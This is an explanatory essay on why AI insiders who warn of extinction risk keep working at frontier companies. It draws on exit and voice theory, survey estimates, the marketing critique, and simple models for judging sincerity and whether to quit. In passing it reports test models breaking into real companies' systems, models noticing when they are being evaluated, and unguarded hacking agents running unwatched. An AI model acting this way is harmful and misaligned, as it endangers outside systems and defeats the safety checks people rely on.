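# Why people who consider their field dangerous keep working in it: insider dissent and whistleblowing

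## Worried insiders and the choices open to them

Insider dissent is objection to an organisation's conduct by people who work in it. In one form that has recurred since the 1940s, scientists and engineers say that their own field could cause a catastrophe, but mostly keep working in it. Some nuclear weapons scientists were in this position, and some AI researchers say they are in it now. Outsiders often conclude that these insiders don't mean the warning, since a person who really expected disaster would leave. Whether that inference, the argument from staying, holds depends on how often people who sincerely believe their work is dangerous stay anyway.

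On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a frontier AI company, one of the few, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, in Hindustan Times, reproduces his posts. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human. He also said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press had told him in private that they were afraid.

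Two of his colleagues agreed in public within a day. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads research at Anthropic on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from present models low and was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

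Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He added that he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make such outcomes less likely, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Both men were still employees when they wrote, and neither said he would leave.

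The figure of more than 10% is Hubinger's personal estimate, not a company forecast. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* states this clearly, but other coverage was less precise. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) credits the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and sets the deadline at "this decade", although the article itself quotes Hubinger correctly. The summary combines Hubinger's probability, which covered the ten years to 2036, with the deadline given by Coxon, who named the end of the decade, about four years away, but gave no probability. Hubinger used "we" when he described the belief that AI could kill everyone, but introduced the number with "I personally".

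Coxon anticipated this objection in his own thread: "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to build it first.

### Exit, voice and disclosure

The usual vocabulary for these choices comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what customers, employees and citizens do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can exit, which means that customers stop buying, employees resign and citizens emigrate. Or they can use voice, which is any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs instead of escaping it, from a quiet word with management to a public protest. Hirschman treats loyalty as an attachment that makes members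 slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. He also thought that voice carries more weight when management knows the member could leave.

Some organisations produce what Hirschman called public evils, which harm members and former members alike. Unlike a customer who changes brands, a person who resigns from such an organisation does not escape its product. Hirschman expected this to keep some people in their jobs, convinced that they had to stay to prevent something worse, and he expected their conviction to strengthen as the organisation deteriorated. A researcher who fears extinction is in this situation. Coxon has resigned, for example, but anything Anthropic builds could still affect him.

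For an insider, meaning anyone who works for the project whose danger is in question, exit and voice come down to five courses of action:

- Silent exit. The person leaves and gives no reason, or a bland one.
- Public exit. The person leaves and says why, as Coxon did.
- Internal voice. The person stays and objects to colleagues, managers or the board.
- Public voice while employed. Hubinger and Marks chose this, as had the more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies who signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow AI development.
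- Disclosure of documents. The person, still employed or not, passes records to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, so that the claim no longer rests on the speaker's word alone.

How often worried people stay is hard to measure by counting, because people who quit silently or object only internally leave little or no public trace. A tally of resignation statements misses everyone who left without making one, and an outsider cannot tell whether a researcher who has never spoken publicly has spent years objecting in meetings or has never objected.

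Whistleblowing overlaps with these five choices. In a 1985 article on organisational dissidence, the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined a whistleblower as a present or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act. Much later research uses this definition. It doesn't require the person to resign, go to the press or copy a document, and a report to the company's own board can qualify. The definition fits AI awkwardly because it requires a practice to disclose, while much of what frightens AI insiders is lawful and their employers discuss it openly. For AI, whistleblowing therefore has to include disclosures about danger as well as wrongdoing.

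Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which revealed that Coxon had left two months before his shares would have vested, called him a whistleblower in its headline. The label is arguable, because he published no records and exposed no particular hidden act. The nearest thing to a disclosure in his thread was the claim that senior people say more frightening things in private than in public. Readers had to take his word for it until Hubinger and Marks supported part of it.

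Exit also varies in how far a person goes. Coxon had already left OpenAI once, for its closest rival, and did not say he was leaving the industry altogether until September. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start another frontier company in 2021, as Huamani (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Worried people also go back in, a move for which Hirschman's scheme has no word. On the Wednesday of the week Coxon left, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined that company's board and its safety committee. He wrote at the time that if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported.

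### Safety researchers, capabilities researchers and executives

Staying means different things in different jobs. Technical work at a frontier AI company falls broadly into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able, and safety work, which is meant to make them less dangerous. Executives oversee both and decide how fast the company moves.

Safety researchers may stay in their field because they believe it is dangerous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He has said that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Marks gives much the same reason. Their work may not have the effect they hope for, but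 we would expect them to stay if they sincerely believed it did, so their staying is poor evidence that they are insincere.

The fear gives a capabilities researcher no such direct reason to do the job. Pretraining research brings more powerful models closer, so someone who does it while fearing them needs a further reason, such as the belief that a less careful rival would otherwise arrive first, the belief that someone else would do the same work anyway, or simply the pay. The argument from staying is stronger against these researchers than against Nanda. Coxon, who was one of them, ended his thread by asking them whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

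Safety and capabilities research overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that executives at both companies have tried to claim that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models mostly seem to keep closer to what users want. If that is right, some safety researchers are adding to the danger they worry about, while some people working on capabilities can tell themselves that they are making models safer.

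Executives differ from other insiders who stay because they have some power to change the company's course. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a category that includes outcomes less severe than extinction. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed the July letter. Executives' statements are harder to interpret than researchers'. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, so a sceptic can treat talk of world-ending power as advertising. Coxon claims that executives instead tone their fears down. Either could be true of a particular executive at a particular time.

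### How common the belief is

Three people's posts cannot show how many of their colleagues agree. The longest series of survey figures comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at the leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four editions of the survey, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

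AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the same as six years before. The median was also 5% on a separate question about AI causing extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but, as Nolan points out, it rose to 10% when the question named human loss of control over AI as the cause. These answers are not quite consistent, because extinction through loss of control cannot be likelier than extinction from AI by any route. Differences in the wording, or in who answered each version, evidently change such estimates by as much as a factor of two.

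Respondents to the 2023 edition estimated the probability that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in Hungarian, describes the method. The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. They received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was now 10%, and the mean was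 18.3%.

Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a chance of 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 edition, reports that the share was already between 38% and 51% that year, depending on the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once the share at 10% or above passes one half. Opinion also varies widely. In December 2024, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or lower and a quarter put it at 25% or higher, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

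Hubinger is considerably more worried than the survey's median respondent, even though their numbers are similar. His number is for the death of all humans within ten years. The general survey question sets no deadline and also counts a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over their affairs.

A researcher can give a 10% estimate without being preoccupied by the risk. Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of very powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents were split almost evenly on speed, as 34% would have been most optimistic about the next five years if worldwide progress were faster, 34% if it were slower and 29% if it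 stayed at the current pace. Evidently, many people think the technology might end human control of the world but do not conclude that the field should slow down.

These figures describe AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work at a frontier company. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents the staff of those companies, who publish less and less at the venues where it collected addresses. The answers also predate the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems. A Cybernews poll from October 2026 was much smaller, with 103 researchers, and did not estimate the risk of extinction. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% of them found it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found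 it somewhat plausible.

The evidence from the companies is testimony. Marks and Coxon both say that the fear is widespread among their colleagues. They were well placed to know, but neither counted how many shared it. The Palisade interviews cover twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, out of 22 people the organisation filmed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half. Palisade concedes that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. One of the twelve, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her on the question of whether such warnings are marketing, because the lab pays her.

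## Does staying show that a warning is insincere?

People who ask why worried insiders keep their jobs may be making one of three arguments, each with a different conclusion about the insider.

Some people think insiders stay because they do not believe their own warnings. Four days after Coxon resigned, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*. On this account, insiders warn of disaster because it sells the product, raises their own status or brings in regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford.

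Others accept that the speaker is sincere but say that the behaviour does not fit the belief. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) asks why anyone would make something they thought had a 25% chance of wiping out their own species, which to him "sounds like a pretty stupid thing to do".

The moral argument also starts from the premise that the warning is sincere, but its conclusion is that a person who believes their field is dangerous has to stop working in it. Its best-known recent proponent is the computer scientist Cal Newport.

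Critics treat these charges as one because the same question can introduce them all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* phrases it as "Then why are you racing to build it?" and says critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development. But evidence that weakens one charge can strengthen another. For example, proof that Hubinger believes every word he wrote would clear him of the marketing charge but strengthen the moral case against him.

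### Newport's argument for stopping

Cal Newport responded in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, published in September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned. He takes Hubinger and Marks at their word. In his reading, employees of an American company have publicly said that they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction, probably cannot prevent its accidental release, and have no interest in stopping. The last claim goes further than what either man said. Neither offered to stop, but the signatories of the July letter had already asked for ways to slow down.

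Newport then narrows the danger to certain kinds of AI agent. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that prompts a language model with its goal and situation, carries out the step the model suggests, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents without alarming results. He worries about agents that have hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few limits on what they may execute, and days to run with nobody watching. He connects these agents with the summer's break-ins. He wants the companies to "stop racing to amplify this very specific type of particularly unstable system", but does not ask Hubinger or Marks to resign. He supports a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggests that Congress might act next.

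Newport does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, but his argument does not depend on whether they can. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, whose author is also sceptical about extinction, explains why with a thought experiment. If a neighbour who does chemistry in his flat told you that his next experiment might help to cure cancer, or might level the building, you would call the police without first working out whether he was right, even if you suspected him of lying. By the same reasoning, anyone who warns that their own work could wipe out humanity ought to give it up, whether or not the warning is correct.

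The comparison is a good argument for outside intervention but a weaker one for requiring any particular employee to quit, because the police remove the danger when they confiscate one man's equipment, whereas the laboratory keeps running after one resignation. Newport also thinks stopping would have almost no effect on projected revenue. Anthropic evidently disagrees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the document that the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. He reports that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. If that is right, Newport is asking for a much larger sacrifice than he thinks. This doesn't refute his argument, since a duty to stop endangering people still applies when stopping requires a large sacrifice.

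### How much staying can prove

The first charge, that insiders do not mean what they say, is inferred from evidence, so we can ask how strong that evidence is. Imagine 200 people who have warned that their own work could cause a catastrophe, half of them sincerely. Before we know who stays, each person has a 50% chance of being sincere. Suppose 90% of the sincere people stay in their jobs. Of the insincere people, 98% stay and the other 2% leave for unrelated reasons.

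That makes 90 sincere people who stay and 98 insincere ones. If we know only that a speaker stayed, the chance that she is sincere is 90 out of 188, or 48%, barely below the 50% we started with. Of the 12 people who leave, 10 are sincere, so seeing someone leave raises the chance to 83%.

In general, if *p* is the starting probability of sincerity, *s* the share of sincere people who stay and *i* the share of insincere people who stay, Bayes' theorem gives:

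P(sincere, given that the person stays) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*i*)

The table keeps *p* at 50% and *i* at 98%, and changes only *s*.

| Sincere people who stay | Chance that someone who stays is sincere | Chance that someone who leaves is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 83% |
| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 9% | 98% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the result depends on how often sincere people stay. Staying is strong evidence of insincerity if nearly all sincere people leave, but close to worthless as evidence if most of them stay. A critic who thinks Hubinger obviously cannot mean what he says is assuming something like the bottom row. The right row may also differ between jobs, since a sincere safety researcher has more reason to stay than a sincere capabilities researcher.

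Leaving is informative in every row because few insincere people do it. Economists call such an action a costly signal because people who lack the belief would seldom give up so much to imitate those who hold it. Coxon made this point himself when he told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The signal is imperfect because leaving can also bring rewards. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and someone who wanted fame more than money might also have left.

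Speaking out while employed can be risky too, but how risky depends on the employer. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) calls Hubinger's statement "officially sanctioned, even approved". If so, Hubinger risked little by making it, and it is weaker evidence of his beliefs than the same words would be from someone who expected to be fired for saying them.

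### What a critic has to assume

A critic who expects sincere people to leave is making several assumptions. One is that leaving lowers the danger, which is doubtful if the company can quickly hire someone equally good. Another is that people act on their beliefs, though many of us hold beliefs that have little effect on what we do. A third is that leaving costs little, which may not be true for someone with unvested shares. Each assumption that fails raises the share of sincere people who stay, bringing it closer to the top row of the table.

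People who demand that insiders disclose what they know also assume that insiders know something the public does not. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticizes Coxon's post as vague, with no proof and no specific examples that regulators could easily act on. That criticism is fair if he had such examples. But his fear was mainly about where the technology is heading, and much of the basis for it is already public, so an employee could share that fear without having anything secret to disclose. For example, Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes Anthropic's draft prospectus, in which the company admits that models may notice when it is testing them and calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

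Staff do have some private knowledge, however. As Axios points out, they work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on future models months ahead. If an insider's alarm came from this early access, she would have something to disclose, and it would be reasonable to ask why she had not tried to do so.

### Testing the marketing explanation

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes several explanations people give for why AI companies warn about AI, and he thinks all of them are clearly false. One is hype, on the theory that a machine able to kill everyone must also be able to handle a firm's paperwork. Another is distraction. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, from a BBC article, as seeing a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims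 of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Alexander says the most popular explanation is that companies want regulation to shut out competitors. The physician Vinay Prasad, in *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*, calls the warnings "a great way to regulate your competitors out of existence".

Several of the warnings came before the people giving them had anything to sell, which suggests that they were not marketing. A year before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Shane Legg said of machines well above human level, "We have almost no idea how to deal with this," according to Truthdig. Alexander links to a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, who did not then work in the technology industry, discussed the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI,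 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Amodei's early warning is the most persuasive evidence of sincerity, because he had no AI company for another eight years. Altman's is less persuasive, because he founded OpenAI within the year. In 2015 he was already hoping for regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which someone planning to enter the field might well want. Early warnings cannot show what anyone believes now, but they do rule out the simplest charge of insincerity, that the companies invented the fear to support their present valuations.

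The sincerity of some later warnings is harder to judge. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites the language model GPT-2 as an early example of fear used as a sales technique. OpenAI said in 2019 that the model was too dangerous for general release, then released it, and the only result was more curiosity about the company. OpenAI would have acted the same way whether it was cynically using fear to attract attention or was sincerely worried and had misjudged the model.

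#### Warnings against the speaker's interest

People without a commercial interest in AI are worried as well. In the December 2024 survey, about half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Most respondents had no shares in an AI company to promote. Alexander infers that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, but the data can't establish this, because nobody has put the same questions to a representative sample of the companies' staff. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also casts suspicion on the organisers, drawing attention to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly ranks AI with nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity. Commercial interest does not reliably lead people to issue warnings, either. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning,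 runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

Anthropic's share sale is a more direct test, because the company was writing for people whose money it wanted. In its draft prospectus, it gave about 80 of 261 pages to risks, compared with 38 of 277 in SpaceX's, and said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies, if any, had told investors that before. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher interviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), thought that small investors now had "every reason to question" whether the company could keep growing.

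The page count is weak evidence of whether the warning is sincere. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, about the version that the company made public in October, Jay Ritter of the University of Florida points out that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning would probably be there whether or not the directors believed it. The filing's treatment of existential risk is more revealing. Mowshowitz found that the subject comes up only briefly, and he thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If talk of extinction attracted capital, the company would have had good reason to discuss it at length in the filing.

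The public reaction also counts against the theory that the warnings are hype. Smith compares the companies to a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave that paralyses its owners and might destroy the human race. Axios reported that in the days after Coxon's post, the companies feared both parties in Congress would rush to slow or stop AI before the election.

None of this rules out the regulatory motive, since a company that wanted regulation would be glad to see Congress alarmed. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company would take that position if it feared being overtaken by someone less careful, or if it wanted to restrict its rivals. A slowdown at the frontier would bind the largest companies first, so it would be an odd way to keep out small ones, though it might suit whichever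 company was ahead when the slowdown began.

#### Private fear and public statements

If the warnings were marketing, they should be stronger in public than in private. Coxon claims that the reverse is true. Executives and senior researchers, he wrote in the thread that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes, "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". This would be strong evidence against the marketing explanation if it were verified, but Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that nobody can verify it independently. Coxon had also worked at Anthropic for only about four months of his three years in the industry, which limits how many of its executives he can have heard speak privately.

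Older records allow a partial check on two executives. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts Altman's 2015 post with his 2023 testimony to Congress. In the testimony, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as possible concerns, but left out the threat to humanity's existence. That looks like the softening Coxon describes. But in a talk that same year, Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". His statements vary with the audience, and it is hard to tell from them what he believes.

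The evidence about Amodei is better because some of it concerns arguments inside OpenAI. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley told executives how a coalition of laboratories might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, and he later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money. Alexander, who retells the episode, also describes Amodei as anxious to the point of paranoia about releasing OpenAI's work. These disputes were private and took place before OpenAI had a commercial product, so they are hard to explain as advertising. They show what Amodei feared then, but running his own company may since have affected his judgement.

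### Sincere warnings that sell, and sincere warnings that are wrong

Some critics accept that the insiders are sincere but still argue that their warnings serve as marketing. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, says in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that the alarm is part of the sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends it. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He writes that "the risk is the justification", because fear leads conscientious people to conclude that they must develop the technology before worse people do.

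This argument is better than the accusation of lying, and tests of sincerity cannot refute it. But it doesn't show that people who stay are insincere, which the argument from staying was supposed to show. Even if Hubinger's warning helps Anthropic raise money, that isn't evidence of whether he believes it.

A sincere forecast can still be wrong. Prasad has "no doubt of the sincerity" of people who say AI might kill everyone, but he has heard "many incorrect prophecies" in medicine. One was Francis Collins's promise that by 2015 doctors would use genomics to choose a patient's blood pressure pill. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the forecast, though he defends Coxon against false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and values his thread as testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

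People on both sides separate the question of whether a warning is sincere from whether the danger is real. Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, argues that writers who have set out these fears in detail for two decades have "earned the right to be treated as sincere", yet he finds the scenario too silly to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares, who do believe it, say that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real. An insider's belief is still some evidence, since she has seen models that outsiders have not. That experience helps her judge what the systems can do this year, but it helps much less in predicting what a superintelligence would do.

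### If it were dangerous, wouldn't they leave?

Defenders of the companies sometimes argue instead that the danger must be small because executives and researchers keep working there. They say these people have families and would not risk their children's lives for any amount of money.

Resigning does not take a family out of reach of a superintelligence, which would be one of Hirschman's public evils, so this argument is wrong to assume that leaving would protect the children. Parents who put the risk at 20% and parents who put it at 0.1% may therefore stay at much the same rate, and if they do, we can't infer from their staying which figure is right.

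A parent might also accept a high risk for a very large benefit. One of the two reasons Smith can think of for building such a technology is the hope that "if it doesn't kill you, it'll make you immortal". Goedecke says that many AI researchers think humanity cannot survive in the long term without superintelligent help. People who believe that could work on AI with a clear conscience and still expect a substantial chance of catastrophe. People like Hubinger have published their risk estimates, so we don't have to guess those estimates from their career decisions.

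The families do give executives a strong motive to avoid a disaster, but according to Hubinger, Anthropic still lacks a method for avoiding one.

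## The reasons insiders give for staying

Several insiders have published their reasons for staying, and the same four keep coming up: someone else would do the work anyway, a careful developer at the front is better than a careless one, safety work needs access to the newest systems, and the benefits of AI outweigh the risk. Few people mention money when they explain their own choice. Marks did cite "commercial incentives" when he explained why AI developers in general carry on, along with their belief that they are racing against less responsible developers.

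### Four reasons and the people who hold them

*Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, by the computer scientist Jeff Clune, begins with the benefits. Clune believes that superintelligence could cure every disease, create abundance and spare the planet further damage, and that these gains will probably outweigh the harm. He recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which works on AI that improves itself, the development Hubinger worries about. He tells readers who fear the technology, "I am one of you." He has thought about the danger for over a decade, has lost sleep over it, and co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* urging humanity to prioritize AI safety.

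The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects that argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), although in November 2025 he too was about to join a company whose technology he fears. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it writing about catastrophic risk from AI, and was going to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify anyone, including Anthropic, in developing superintelligence, and that even a purely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research catches up.

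Clune compares a world that has superintelligence with one that never gets it, whereas Carlsmith compares building it now with building it later. Carlsmith's comparison is more useful, because hardly anyone in this dispute wants to give up the benefits for good. People with leukaemia or Alzheimer's would die during a delay. But to justify building now, Clune would have to show that these deaths outweigh the danger that a delay would remove, and he doesn't try to.

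He may think he has no need to, because he also believes "it's inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI", so the best he can do is help to make it safe. Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, gave a less earnest version of this argument in June 2025. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as realising that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and deciding that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. But he warns that people can also use this possibility as an excuse to be part of the action, and Musk's version sounds much like such an excuse.

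Even if someone is bound to build superintelligence eventually, it doesn't follow that any particular employee is replaceable. One very good researcher could still bring the date forward by some weeks, leaving safety researchers with that much less time.

Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest case for having a careful developer at the frontier of AI. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in early 2025, and is married to Anthropic's president. He is also frightened, and rates humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10 in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. He thinks a competitive company can do things that an outsider cannot: make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, attract staff by being responsible and so push rivals to become more responsible too, and tell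 the world what the most powerful models are doing. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had made a related argument for building one first.

There is some evidence that rivals copy safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year. But a policy lowers the risk only if the company keeps to it when that becomes expensive. Karnofsky himself says that anyone who trusts an AI company because of one ironclad promise will be disappointed. Carlsmith is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

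Access to the newest systems is mainly a safety researcher's reason. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career guide that the charity substantially updated in 2024, lists what a safety researcher gains inside: stronger models, more computing power, better information and stronger collaborators. Carlsmith's case is even clearer, because only Anthropic decides what goes into Claude's instructions. Not all critics dispute this. As The Next Web points out, Coxon called the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but he did not call it fake.

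### A rule for deciding

One way to weigh these reasons against each other is to put them into a single sum. Imagine a researcher whose job does some harm, because it brings dangerous systems closer, and some good, because part of it makes them safer. Call the harm *c* and the good *s*. If she left, her replacement would do a share *r* of the harm and a share *q* of the good. Leaving in public would have a further effect, *v*, for instance if her warning persuaded a legislator to act. Then:

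Value of leaving = (1 − *r*)*c* + *v*

Value of staying = (1 − *q*)*s*

Suppose *c* is 20, *r* is 0.95, *s* is 10, *q* is 0.7 and *v* is 1. Her replacement would do 95% of the harm, so leaving prevents only 1 unit, and her public statement adds 1 unit of benefit, for a total of 2. Her replacement would do 70% of the good, so staying preserves 3 units of good. Since 3 is more than 2, she should stay, but changing any one of several numbers reverses the answer.

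| Change | Leaving | Staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | Stay |
| Replacement does half the harm (*r* = 0.5) | 11 | 3 | Leave |
| Public exit has more effect (*v* = 5) | 6 | 3 | Leave |
| Replacement does 95% of the good (*q* = 0.95) | 2 | 0.5 | Leave |

These numbers are invented, and the original result is fragile. If we change one number at a time, staying is better only while *r* is above 0.9, *v* is below 2 and *q* is below 0.8. The size of the harm matters surprisingly little. With *r* at 0.95, *c* would have to double to 40 before leaving was as good as staying. Someone convinced that she is replaceable can therefore become much more frightened of her work and still conclude that she should stay.

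In the bottom row, her safety work is as replaceable as the rest of her job. People often reason that someone else would do the same harm if they left, but forget that someone else might also do the same good. Clune, for example, argues that self-improving AI is coming no matter who builds it, but doesn't ask whether someone else would make it equally safe if he stepped aside.

There can be a good reason to treat the two differently. If capable engineers are plentiful and people who understand the dangers are scarce, *r* will be high and *q* low. 80,000 Hours thinks safety posts are hard to fill. But Karnofsky says he has noticed that when all of a company's safety people leave, it moves capabilities staff into their jobs, because it still wants good safety work done. If so, *q* may be higher than safety researchers like to think. Worse, a safety researcher who joins such a company may free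 someone else to stay on capabilities work.

*r* may also be lower than people suppose. The 80,000 Hours guide rejects the idea that taking a harmful job does no harm because many others applied for it. The company presumably offered the job to the applicant it thought best, so the runner-up would probably do the work less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest these companies are short of talent. A company that is hiring every good researcher it can find would have hired the runner-up anyway, so when someone leaves, it has one fewer researcher.

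The rule also covers the other reasons. If Clune is right that the benefits outweigh the risks, *c* is negative and his leaving would remove no harm. If the replacement would be more reckless, *r* is greater than 1 and leaving makes things worse. But the rule leaves out what the researcher would do next, which was Carlsmith's main uncertainty about his own move. If she could do 2 units of good at an independent safety organisation, leaving would be worth 4 in the original example, and she should go.

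### George the chemist, and harms that many people cause

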